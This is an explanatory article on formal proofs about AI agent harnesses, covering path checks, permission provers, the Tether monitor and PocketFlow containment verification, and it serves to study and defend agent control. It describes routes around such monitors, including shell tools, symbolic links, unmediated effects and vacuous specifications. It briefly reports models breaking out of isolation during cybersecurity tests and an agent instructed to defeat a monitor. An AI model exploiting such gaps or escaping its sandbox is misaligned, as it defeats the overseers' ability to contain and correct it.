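# Verified components and verified systems in AI safety claims

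## AI agents, their harnesses and formal proof

An AI agent is a trained AI model running inside ordinary software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. Engineers can prove mathematically that parts of this software are correct, with a computer checking every step, and laboratories, companies and academics all published such work in 2026. Each proof covers only the part it is about, and whether the whole agent is safe is a much larger question. A short report of the proof can easily blur this distinction.

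The model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file. Engineers call the software around it the harness (also "wrapper" or "agentic framework"). The harness calls the model repeatedly, offers it tools, carries out or refuses the actions it proposes, and stops the run. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records the usual shorthand that an agent equals a model plus a harness.

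"Harness" has no single agreed meaning. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it as the software layer between the model and its environment, which excludes the model's weights, its training data and the thing the agent works on. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) requires four things: a loop, a tool interface, some management of the text given to the model, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. An engineer at Red Hat would reserve the word for the instructions and custom tools that help an agent do good work, and would give the loop and the isolation layer other names. In older usage, a "test harness" or "evaluation harness" is a program that runs software or a model through set tasks and records the results. Readers of a claim about a "verified harness" therefore need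 to check which software it refers to. The broad sense, all the software around the model, suits safety claims best because it covers every layer.

### One tool call, from output to effect

Suppose a company gives an agent one folder, `/work/project`, and one tool, `read_file`. An employee asks the agent to summarize the meeting notes.

The harness sends the model that request with a description of the tool, which includes its name and the requirement for a file path. The model produces a short structured output naming `read_file` and the path `/work/project/notes.txt`. No file has been opened yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness extracts the path from the output and runs whatever checks its developers built in. If the path fails a check, the harness sends the model an error message. If it passes, the harness has the operating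 system open the file and gives the contents to the model as new input. The model then either proposes another call or writes its summary.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same round trip, in which the application runs the code. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic instead runs the code on its own servers, which changes whose software to inspect. The company deploying the agent then sees only what ran and what came back.

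The harness has a large effect on what a given model does. Gertler and colleagues cite a set of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite an OpenAI result that is more directly about safety. After its models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI built a new evaluation. In preliminary experiments, it found that the models' propensity to attack systems outside the exercise could fall more than 100-fold under the production harness and system prompt. This figure comes from one developer and one evaluation, but it helps explain why people who want firm guarantees about agents look to the harness. The harness is also conventional program code, which engineers know how to prove things about. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) observe that safety methods usually rely on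 properties of the model itself, such as successful alignment training, and that none of these properties can be formally verified.

### A path check and its proof

The file path check illustrates what a proof involves. It is meant to reject any path that leads outside `/work/project`.

Checking that a path's text begins with `/work/project` doesn't ensure that the file is in that folder. The path `/work/project/../payroll/salaries.txt` passes the check but leads to the payroll folder, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". The path `/work/project-old/keys.txt` also passes, although `project-old` is a different folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability listings, describes the second mistake in a published file tool for AI agents. The tool could expose files when a path shared its opening characters with an allowed folder.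 The developers fixed it in a later version.

Formal verification can rule out such mistakes for every possible path. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a systematic process that uses mathematical reasoning and proof to verify that a system satisfies its desired properties, behaviour or specification. In practice it means a machine-checked proof that a mathematical description of the software satisfies a written specification. The pieces for the path check are as follows.

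**The specification** is the precise statement of what the function must do. It needs an exact meaning for "where a path leads", so define `resolve`: start with an empty list and read the names in the path from left to right. Add an ordinary name to the end of the list, remove the last name on meeting `..` (if there is one to remove), and ignore a single dot. The payroll path above resolves to the list work, payroll, salaries.txt. Now the requirement fits on one line:

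> For every path p: if the check accepts p, then resolve(p) begins with work, project.

A function that refuses every path satisfies this specification but is useless. To exclude it, the specification has to be "the check accepts p exactly when resolve(p) begins with work, project". The project behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a well-known correctness proof, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

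**The mathematical description of the code** is needed because a proof requires exact meanings, and much of the behaviour of everyday programming languages has no exact definition. Developers can write the function in a language designed for verification, such as Dafny, in which the program and its specification are written together. Alternatively, someone can translate existing code into a proof language such as Lean, but the translation may differ from the original. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that an AI model doing the translation can omit an error path and the proofs will still succeed. Suppose the description here is a loop that keeps a list of folder names, updates it name by name, and at the end compares the first two entries with work and project.

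**The proof** is an argument by induction. The claim is that after the loop has read the first k names, its list equals `resolve` of those k names. With k = 0 both lists are empty. If the claim holds for k names, the next name is an ordinary one, two dots or a single dot, and in each case the loop changes its list exactly as the definition prescribes, so the claim holds for k + 1. It therefore holds for the whole path, however long. The function accepts exactly when the list begins with work, project, which is what the specification demands. Try the same argument on the one-line version and it breaks down, because matching the opening characters of the text tells you nothing about the resolved list. (*A Simple and Intuitive Algorithm for Preventing Directory Traversal Attacks* (2019) also treats paths as stacks of folders, and gives a written proof for its own check.)

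**The checker** is a program that goes through the proof and rejects it if any step fails to follow. In Lean this is the kernel, a deliberately small program. *What is the kernel?* explains that because the kernel is independent, nobody has to trust the elaborate tools that found the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a different approach in Dafny, where the programmer annotates the code with specifications and an automatic solver handles the resulting logical obligations.

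It matters less and less who writes the proof. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) sets out a ten-step workflow in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, builds the verified programs. People still have to read the statement being proved. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a large project in pure mathematics that gathers its definitions and main theorems into a single file of 170 lines, less than 1% of the whole, so that readers can see what has been proved.

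### How a proof differs from a test

A test checks the function's answers only on the paths the tester chooses, and there are always more. With only ten possible folder names, there are 10²⁰ paths twenty names long, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. The one-paragraph induction above covers every path. Companies that sell proof-based products emphasize this contrast. *Proofs, Not Statistics*, by the security vendor Raucle, compares the company's proofs with the industry's stock phrase "tested against 10,000 attacks", which leaves the buyer to infer that the next attack will fail too.

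Tests also have an advantage, because they run the real program on a real machine. *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes another flaw in the file tool that had the prefix bug. It involved symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that redirect to somewhere else on the disk. If a link named `shared` inside `/work/project` points to `/home`, the path `/work/project/shared/keys.txt` resolves, by the definition given earlier, to a place inside the folder, but the operating system opens `/home/keys.txt`. The induction proof is still valid, since `resolve` treats a path as a string of names and doesn't account for links, but a single test with a link would have exposed the problem.

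### Component, system, boundary, trusted base

The path check is one *component* of the *system*, which is the whole deployment: the model, the harness, its tools and settings, the computer it runs on, the files, and the employees who give it work and approve its actions.

The *verification boundary* is the line between what the proof covers and what people rely on without proof. In the example, it encloses only one function, which takes path text and returns yes or no. The proof relates the function's output to its input.

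The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to hold in practice but that nobody has proved. For the path check it includes at least these:

- the specification, including the definition of `resolve`, which has to match how the operating system really follows paths
- the translation from the running code to its mathematical description, or the compiler that turns verified source into a running program
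- the checker
- the code that calls the path check before each `read_file` and obeys a "no"
- the absence of anyone who can swap a link into the folder between the check and the opening of the file

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues persuasively that a long list of assumptions like this is a strength, though it can look like a weakness. Faults can still occur in what is assumed, but when every assumption is stated, a person deciding whether to trust the system can examine a few specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code.

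The model is not on the list because the path check gives the right answer whatever path the model produces, by mistake or deliberately. Proofs about harnesses are appealing because nobody has to trust the model for a guarantee like this one. But readers can easily mistake such a proof for a finding about the model. Moon and Varshney, who verified a small agent framework called PocketFlow, state next to their code that the stand-in for the AI "is not proved safe".

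### From the path check to the agent

Here are two sentences the company might publish:

> The path check is proved correct.
>
> The agent is proved safe.

A proof that the path check is correct does not prove that the agent cannot read files the check would block. If the agent also has a tool that runs shell commands, as most coding agents do, the model can output a command that prints `/home/keys.txt`. The harness runs the command without passing the path to the check, so the agent reads the file even though the proof is still valid.

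Removing the shell does not make the claim true. The agent can still read a confidential contract inside the permitted folder and, if it has an email tool, send it to the wrong person. It can also follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a file, or write a false summary of the notes. Gertler and colleagues describe a related case, in which a properly isolated program destroys work inside its own workspace without authorisation.

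The path check had a one-line specification, but nobody has written a specification for the safety of an agent. Much of what people mean by "safe", such as giving honest summaries, depends on what text means rather than on where a path leads. Without a specification there is no theorem to prove, so "proved safe" has no precise meaning. The company could truthfully publish a narrower claim, that its `read_file` tool will not open a file outside the project folder, provided the listed assumptions hold. That guarantee is useful, especially in a harness where reading files is the main risk.

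### Who writes such claims, and who relies on them

In 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that the model Opus 5.5 had formalised the company's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean, and that this had led to sixteen sets of code changes fixing bugs. According to Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification firm Runtime Verification, some readers took the post to mean that verification now only takes a prompt, while others dismissed the effort entirely.

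Vendors write more, and they write for customers. NVIDIA lists "formal policy verification" among the features of OpenShell, its software for running agents under restrictions. *Prove it part 1*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, introduces startups to the division's proof-based tools, including Cedar, a language for writing access rules. EMILIA Protocol, a smaller company, titled its 2026 announcement *We formally verified an AI-safety protocol*. The verified property is that an agent cannot take an irreversible action without a signed human approval. Researchers face a similar problem, because a title or abstract must summarize pages of conditions.

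Few of the people who receive these safety claims can read Lean or Dafny. A buyer choosing between two agent products may have only a sentence in a brochure, and the public usually has even less, such as a headline or a post. Regulators are somewhat better placed because they can demand documents. Gertler and colleagues find provisions relevant to the harness in the EU AI Act and in laws in Colorado and South Korea, but none of these laws prescribes a common record of which harness and configuration a given model ran in.

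## What a proof about an agent's harness establishes

"Verified harness" can refer to a list of permissions, the program that applies the list, the code of an add-on, or the loop that runs the whole agent. Researchers and companies published proofs or proof methods for each of these in 2026, and what remains unproved differs in each case.

### A permission policy

NVIDIA's OpenShell includes a policy prover. Whoever runs an agent writes a policy listing what the agent may use, such as folders, network hosts and types of request, and sets an outer limit that no policy should exceed. According to the product page, NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the prover either establishes that the policy's permissions stay within the limit or identifies a specific action that exceeds it.

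Tools of this kind translate the policy and the limit into logic. A program called a solver then searches for an action that the policy allows but the limit does not. If it proves there is none, the policy is within the limit for every action the formulas can express. Suppose the limit lets an agent read from a code-hosting site but not write to it, and someone proposes an integration that includes write access. The solver would return a write request to that site, so the reviewer would know exactly what the change lets through. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents the approach as a way to reason about permission changes in long-running agents. OpenShell is now adopting Cedar, AWS's language for access rules. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as one reason, meaning that an algorithm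 can always determine whether one policy allows more than another.

The proof helps anyone who has to approve such changes, but it covers only what NVIDIA calls "modeled permissions". Other parts of OpenShell enforce the policy. Kernel-level controls restrict file and network access, and a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outbound requests. The proof about the policy would still be correct if a bug in the supervisor let a forbidden request through, or if the operator had set the limit far too wide.

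*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the check considers one action at a time. A policy might let an agent copy files into a report and also upload reports. Each action is allowed, but together they can leak a customer list.

### The engine that applies a policy

Tether, a policy engine from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and two American universities, handles this kind of sequence. In the paper's running example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the upload command again. The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor has to track what happened in between. Tether gives every file a sensitivity label and passes the label on when data moves. After the copy, the report carries the inventory's label, and a rule against uploading sensitive files blocks the second upload.

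Tether must also determine what a shell command does, which is hard to predict from its text. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back network requests, and records the system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). A component called Isolate translates these calls into eleven abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. The policy engine evaluates the actions, and Tether then commits the command's effects or discards them.

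The team wrote the engine in Lean, so the definition in the proofs is also the program that runs. Some of the theorems prove that, for any policy, the order of the rules makes no difference, a denied action leaves the labels unchanged, and adding a permissive rule never cancels an existing denial. Another theorem, called "non-bypassability", proves that when a policy includes a required sub-policy, no other rule can override that sub-policy's denials. It does not prove that an agent cannot get around the monitor, which the paper assumes in its threat model.

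Sistla and colleagues also proved seven invariants of the 24-rule policy they used in their experiments. One is that data labeled "secret" never enters the agent's context if the agent starts without any. Another is that sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services. These theorems cover sequences of abstract actions of any length, so they are much stronger than a check on single actions.

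The theorems are still about abstract actions. Nobody has proved that Isolate reports the right ones, and Sistla and colleagues call this mapping the "semantic contract" on which the guarantees rest. If Isolate misses a copy, the report keeps its harmless label and the engine allows the upload, just as the theorems describe. The team tested the mapping in two ways. They generated random file workflows for which they knew the right answer, and they instructed an AI agent to defeat the monitor. Early versions had gaps, including one involving hard links (second names for the same file). Over three versions, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0%. This is good evidence, but it comes from testing on ten tasks rather than from a proof.

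The labels also need checking, because people assign them. A confidential file that nobody has labelled gets the default label, and the invariants give it only the protection that label carries.

In the main experiments, Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. "In scope" means that Tether could trace every action in the run. The scope excludes background processes and database queries, which a stricter policy can block outright. It also excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as putting malicious code into a file the agent is allowed to edit. By the team's count, 28.2% of trajectories on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need something that can read and understand content, which no formal monitor does.

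### A skill's scripts and dispatch code

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) separates the scripts from the model's reading of the instructions. Existing tools can analyse the scripts, which are ordinary programs, but not how the model reads the instructions.

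The property in question is capability containment. A skill comes with a declared set D of capabilities, for example reading files or using the network. A session produces a trace τ, the sequence of tool calls and script effects, and Π(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear in it. The skill is contained if Π(τ) ⊆ D in every session. Metere offers three methods that together aim at a certificate of this:

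- Static analysis reads each script without running it and computes a set of effects at least as large as the real one. If even this set stays within D, so does the script.
- Typed dispatch sits between the model and the tools and rejects any call whose capability is outside D.
- Bounded model checking goes through every possible sequence of calls up to a fixed length. With ten declared capabilities, one extra symbol for "anything else" and eight calls, there are 11⁸ sequences, about 214 million, which a computer can enumerate.

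The third method covers sequences only up to the chosen length. The second depends on the runtime intercepting every tool call before it reaches the host machine, which Metere assumes. Metere also leaves verification of the model out of scope and treats the model as an adversary that can request anything.

The definition of containment is also weaker than it may sound, because Π(τ) records the kinds of capability without their details. A skill that declares file reading and network access can read the payroll and send it to a stranger's server, and the session is still contained. A proof of containment shows that the declaration is complete, but the buyer still has to judge whether the declared capabilities are acceptable.

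### The loop of a whole framework

Moon and Varshney verified the loop that runs the agent, using an approach they call containment verification. To their knowledge, this was the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. The framework is PocketFlow, whose original version is about 100 lines long. A developer builds a graph of nodes, each of which does one job, and the loop moves from node to node along the edge whose label matches the action the current node produced. LangChain and other larger frameworks contain a similar loop.

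The loop depends on a model's answers, which nobody can specify in advance, so Moon and Varshney assume nothing about them except their type. They declare the call to the model in Dafny as a method with no body and the return type `Action`, which forces the verifier to allow for every value of that type. Specialists call this havoc semantics. The proof succeeds only if the loop behaves properly for any action the model might return, much as a proof about a lift controller has to hold whichever buttons the passengers press.

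This proof applies equally to an honest model, a model that an attacker has hijacked with planted text, and a random number generator.

PocketFlow's action interface, as Moon and Varshney set it up, has four variants, and every model output has to take one of these forms before it reaches the verified loop. The loop enforces three rules:

- It reads a file only if the path is under a configured workspace root.
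- It calls a tool only if the tool is on an allowlist.
- It takes another step only while it is within a fixed limit on steps.

All three are boundary properties: software can check them on actions, their arguments and recorded state without judging what the model means or intends. Such rules are more useful when the actions are narrower. If one action were "run this shell command", the loop could apply its rules perfectly and the command could still do almost anything. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this and advise framework developers to keep their interfaces narrow.

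### Matching two machines step by step

The proof involves two descriptions of the loop. The abstract machine describes only the permitted behaviour. The concrete machine is closer to the real program and adds details such as a history of steps and a flag for having halted. At each step, either machine starts in state s, receives an action a from the model, emits an event e, and moves to a new state s′. The event is either an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file, or "no effect" when the loop rejects the action. A safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step has to satisfy.

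It is easier to prove the abstract machine safe, because there is less of it. To carry the result over, Moon and Varshney define a relation between abstract and concrete states, and another between abstract and concrete events, and require three things:

1. The two starting states match.
2. Whenever the states match and the concrete machine takes a step on action a, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action such that the two events correspond and the new states match again.
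3. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

Computer scientists call this a forward-simulation refinement. If the workspace is `/work/project` and the model requests `/work/project/notes.txt`, the concrete machine emits a read event, adds the path to its record and updates its history. The abstract machine emits the corresponding event and adds the path to its simpler record, so the two machines still match. If the model then requests `/home/keys.txt`, both machines emit a "no effect" event and neither adds the path to its record.

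Theorem 3.2 shows that the concrete machine satisfies its own policy at every step, whatever chooses the actions, if two premises hold. The abstract machine must satisfy its policy at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and the concrete machine must refine the abstract one in the sense of the three conditions.

Any run of the concrete machine starts in a state that matches an abstract one, by condition 1. Applying condition 2 to each step in turn builds a run of the abstract machine on the same actions. The first premise covers that run because it covers all sequences of actions. Condition 3 then implies that the concrete run is also safe at every step.

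The result holds even if the model is scheming, because any strategy produces a sequence of actions, and the first premise covers every such sequence. It also holds if the model is random, since each run still produces a single sequence. Dafny checks both premises for PocketFlow and the argument that combines them.

### From the theorem to running software

Theorem 3.2 is about two mathematical machines. Corollary 3.3 extends it to deployed software by assuming that every effect the running software has on the outside world corresponds to an event of the concrete machine. Under that assumption, every such effect satisfies the policy.

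Dafny can't check this assumption, because it concerns everything around the verified code. Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity, and the older general term is complete mediation. It fails if, for example, a workflow node opens a network connection directly in Python. The theorem doesn't apply to that connection, because it is an effect with no corresponding event. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified loop inside a sandbox that blocks such routes.

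The guarantee applies to the Python that Dafny's compiler generates from the verified source. PocketFlow's original code has a loop with the same design but no proof. Moon and Varshney ran the generated version on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This tested the compilation step, which they didn't verify.

The trusted base of the deployed system consists of:

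- the policy, meaning the three rules as written
- the relations that match concrete states and events to abstract ones
- effect exclusivity
- the code that turns the model's raw text into a value of type `Action` and hands it to the loop
- the Dafny verifier and compiler

Moon and Varshney list three ways a deployed system could still fail. The refinement proof might not go through, an effect might bypass the modelled events, or the policy might have what they call a property-completeness gap, meaning that it doesn't express what people wanted. Only the first failure produces an error, because Dafny rejects the proof.

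The rules for PocketFlow illustrate the last one. In the published theorem, the file rule is `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`. If this function compares characters, as its name suggests, it accepts the payroll path that the naive check in the previous section wrongly accepted, and the proof still holds. The tool rule checks only which tool the agent calls, not the arguments, so an email tool on the allowlist can send anything to anyone. Containment verification can handle rules about arguments, but this policy has none.

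### A safety rule about an empty list

Moon and Varshney used a seven-phase pipeline built on two Claude models to write the specification, the concrete machine and the proof. A model given the code may write a specification that merely describes it, which would make the proof trivial. To prevent this, the step that derives the safety property normally receives only the interface and a template for the rules, a restriction Moon and Varshney call an information barrier. They ran the pipeline four times, with and without the barrier on each of two workflows.

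Each specification had to pass three checks before the final verification. First, it had to parse and type-check within thirty seconds. Second, verification had to fail after the pipeline removed nearly all the content of the proof's central invariant and emptied its lemmas, since a specification that still passed would require nothing of the proof. Third, verification had to fail after an AI model inserted a plausible modelling error into the proof.

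Dafny accepted every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the workflow. All four runs passed all three checks, even though a safety rule in one of them provided no protection.

The workflow in that run answers questions by looking up documents. Its sensitive operation is reading a document, and it has a list called `docs_read` and an allowlist called `allowed_docs`. The template for the safety rules had neither. Its closest equivalents were `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`, with the rule that everything in the first list must appear in the second. Without the barrier, the AI model could see from the code that reading a document was not a tool call, so it wrote a specification in which `tool_calls` never changes. The list stays empty in every possible run, and the rule is true because there are no calls to check.

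Logicians call a statement about every member of an empty set vacuously true. The rule "every email in the log went to an approved address" is vacuously true of any harness that never logs its emails. The theorem about the document workflow was vacuous in the same way. It was correct and machine-checked, but it did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

The quality checks missed this because they tamper only with the proof file and test the invariant that links the two machines. That invariant was fine, and it failed when damaged, as it should. None of the checks tested whether each safety rule ever has anything to apply to. Moon and Varshney report the problem and propose a further check, which would require that the list behind each rule can become non-empty.

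With the barrier on, the pipeline did better on the same workflow. Oddly, it recorded each document as an entry in `tool_calls`, so the rule was not vacuous, but a reader has to know that "tool" means "document" to understand what the rule guarantees.

Four runs are too few to show how common empty rules are, but there is other evidence that AI models often get specifications wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which models translated plain language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better.

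### How far "independent of alignment" goes

The paper's full title is *Containment Verification: AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment*. The words "Independent of Alignment" are accurate, because the three rules hold for any model, whether or not training gave it good aims.

The phrase "AI safety guarantees" is much broader than what a proof about an agent's harness establishes. Moon and Varshney write in their impact statement that a verified containment layer is "not a complete safety solution", and they exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation. What an agent does with its permitted actions still depends on the model, so alignment still matters there. For example, the agent could write a false summary of a file it is allowed to read.

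It is reasonable to argue that many of the worst outcomes require some action on the outside world, which a harness could in principle block. Examples include stealing model weights, making an irreversible payment and tampering with monitoring software. But the PocketFlow policy has no rule about payments or network traffic, beyond keeping tools for them off the allowlist. A model could also talk an employee into making the payment using only text, without calling a tool.

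The paper also ranks safety methods by the strength of the guarantee they can offer:

| Guarantee | Situations it covers | Methods that Moon and Varshney place here |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | The inputs someone has tested | Red teaming, monitoring a model's written reasoning, protocols for supervising untrusted models, sandboxes |
| Distributional | Inputs from a stated distribution | Alignment training, steering a model's internal activations |
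| Universal | Every value of the action type | Containment verification |

This ranking orders guarantees by how many situations they cover and leaves out which property they guarantee, which can matter more. A hospital would probably prefer good test results showing that its agent reports drug doses correctly to a universal guarantee that the agent stops after fifty steps. The placement of sandboxes is also debatable. Moon and Varshney put them in the lowest class because developers audit today's production sandboxes rather than prove them correct, but the seL4 kernel shows that isolation software can be proved correct too.

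Moon and Varshney also argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, since it depends on ordinary code matching its description. This is true of the theorem, but it is less reassuring for a deployment, which also relies on an unproved parser, Python runtime and operating system. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and gives an attacker full control of the machine. A more capable model is more likely to find such flaws, even though it doesn't add any to the trusted base.

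Even if a harness perfectly enforces its rules on actions, the task as a whole can end in a bad state. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks, and they describe runtime monitors' guarantees as limited to single steps or short horizons. Tether's invariants, which appeared after their search, cover sequences of any length. But they concern the movement of data and the protection of files and privileges, and don't establish that the agent did its job safely. The review also describes a study of agents handling transactions in which a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues want other studies to replicate this result, which comes from a single study.

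With its conditions included, the strongest statement that the PocketFlow proof supports is roughly this:

Under three conditions, the verified PocketFlow loop will not read a path that fails its workspace rule, call a tool not on its allowlist, or exceed its step limit, whatever actions the model chooses. Every effect the agent can have must go through this loop, the loop's formal description must match the software in use, and Dafny and the code that turns the model's output into actions must work correctly.

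## When a proof about a part supports a claim about the whole agent

The PocketFlow guarantee applies to a deployed agent only if someone shows that the guarantee's conditions hold in the deployment. Computer scientists call the general method *assume-guarantee reasoning*, and they use it when many parts run together and it is easier to verify one part at a time.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Each part gets a contract, which consists of an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that component M ensures G in any surroundings where A holds. Let E stand for everything M runs alongside, which for a harness includes the model, the other tools, the operating system and the staff. The basic rule is:

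> If ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ E ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M ∥ E ⟨G⟩.

Here "true" is an assumption that always holds, and M ∥ E means M and E running together. Under this rule, if the component guarantees G whenever A holds, and everything around it makes A hold, then the whole system has G.

A proof about a harness establishes only ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩. If A is false, the contract is still valid but does not establish whether G holds. For the path check described earlier, A includes the condition that every file read goes through the check. A shell tool makes A false because it can read files without the check, so the system loses the guarantee even though the proof is unchanged.

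Sometimes a component's assumption stays true only for as long as the component keeps its guarantee. Suppose the harness reads its rules from a settings file outside the project folder. It guarantees that the agent writes only inside the folder, assuming the settings are intact, and the settings stay intact as long as the agent writes only inside the folder. Put this way, the argument is circular, because the assumption and the guarantee could fail together. It becomes sound if it proceeds one action at a time. The settings are intact at the start. If they are intact when the agent takes its nth action, the harness blocks any write outside the folder, so they are still intact for action n + 1. Someone still has to check that the file was right at launch and that nobody else can edit it.

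A contract is more useful when its assumptions are weaker. Moon and Varshney compare a verified harness to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the harness, because the rods depend very little on the rest of the reactor, while a verified harness depends heavily on the software around it.

### Four conditions for a harness proof

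Suppose an online shop gives its customer-service agent a `refund` tool, and the shop has proved that its harness never approves a single refund above $100. The shop would like to claim that the agent cannot pay anyone more than $100 at a time. Take any payment the agent makes in practice. The claim holds for that payment if:

- the payment went through the harness's refund check (complete mediation)
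- the running check behaves as its formal description does, and the proof checker was right to accept the proof (a sound trusted base)
- the running harness has the same code and settings as the one in the proof (unchanged software)
- software can check the rule, and the rule expresses what the shop means (a boundary property, correctly written)

Since this could be any payment, the claim then holds for all of them, whichever model chose them and for whatever reason.

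Each condition can fail in an ordinary way. If the agent also has a web browser and a login for the staff payments page, it can issue a refund there and the check never runs. If the check compares only numbers, it approves a refund of 100 pounds, which is worth more than $100. A manager might raise the limit during a sale and forget to lower it again. If the shop wants refunds to go only to customers who deserve them, no check on the amount can test for that.

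The four conditions do not require the model to stay the same, so the $100 limit still holds if the shop replaces its model, whereas the shop would have to collect its test results again. But a new model may use its permitted refunds quite differently, so other claims about the agent may no longer hold. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, a consultant's commentary on AI certification, argues that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. On this view, the approval needs to be reconsidered if an agent thought to be contained turns out to have internet access, even if the model's weights have not changed. The four conditions lead to the same conclusion, since new access can break complete mediation.

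### What a monitor can enforce

No harness can enforce certain rules, however well its developers verify it. The classic study of these limits, Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has information about what has happened so far, but not about what will happen later or what would have happened in a different run.

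The monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point. More exactly, if a run breaks the rule, some finite opening stretch of the run must already have broken it, and no continuation can undo the violation. "No refund above $100" has this form because the first larger refund breaks the rule. Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*. The term is much narrower than the everyday word "safety", so a reader could easily take "we proved a safety property" to mean more than it does.

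"Every customer eventually gets an answer" does not have this form. However long a customer has waited, the answer might still come, so the monitor can never determine that the run has broken the rule. With a 24-hour deadline, the monitor could detect a violation, but stopping the agent wouldn't produce an answer.

Rules about what an outsider can learn are difficult for another reason. A monitor checks only one run at a time, but a leak may be visible only when runs are compared. Suppose the agent tells most customers "we'll look into it" but asks those with a fraud flag on their account to telephone. Each reply is harmless by itself, but someone who compares two can work out who has a flag. The usual remedy is a stricter rule about single runs, such as never letting the agent read the flag. Tether's labels similarly turn a concern about leaks into a rule about where labelled data may go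 in one run. Such rules can be enforced, but they also block some harmless uses.

Schneider's monitors can only stop a program, whereas a harness can refuse one action and let the agent continue. But a harness can't enforce some properties that the theory allows. For example, "never lie to a customer" could count as a safety property, since an agent that lies does so at a definite moment. The harness still can't enforce it, because it can't compute whether a sentence is a lie.

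### Four hundred refunds

In the shop example, the proved rule caps each refund at $100, so n refunds total at most 100n dollars, but the rule doesn't limit n. If a fraudster persuades the agent, or the agent misreads a message about faulty goods, it can make 400 refunds of $100 and pay out $40,000 while every refund satisfies the rule.

The shop can fix this with a daily cap. The harness keeps a running total *T*, which starts at zero each day, and approves a refund of *a* dollars only if *a* is between 0 and 100 and *T* + *a* is at most 2,000. After each approval, it adds *a* to *T*. The proof is another short induction. *T* starts below the cap and no approved refund can take it above, so the day's refunds never exceed $2,000.

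The requirement that a be at least 0 is easy to leave out. Without it, the model could propose a "refund" of −$500, which lowers T and allows another $500 of real refunds. T would still never exceed 2,000, so a proof of that statement would succeed without a warning.

The cap also works only if there is a single total. If the shop runs two copies of the harness at busy times, each with its own T, the day's limit becomes $4,000. If the copies share a total but don't coordinate their updates, both can read $1,950 at once and each approve $50 more, bringing the day's spending to $2,050. Moon and Varshney say their formal machine leaves out concurrency, so a shop that added a cap like this to their framework would have to handle it separately.

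Even if the shop gets all of this right, the agent can still send twenty $100 refunds to a single fraudster. The shop could add a rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order, once per order, and never for more than the price. That prevents refunds to strangers as long as the order records are correct, which is a new assumption. A genuine customer who falsely claims that a kettle is broken still gets the money, because the harness can't detect the lie from the arguments of the refund call.

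The cap can also cause harm. If the shop recalls a faulty product and owes fifty customers $100 each, the harness blocks thirty of the refunds that day, even though it is working as proved.

### Safety as a property of the whole

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of whole systems and emerges from how their parts interact. One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during descent, and the software mistook it for touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for this interaction.

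In contract terms, the software guaranteed that the engines would stop only after touchdown, on the assumption that the signal occurred only at touchdown. The software's environment did not satisfy that assumption. A proof that the software met its written requirements would have succeeded, but it would not have prevented the crash.

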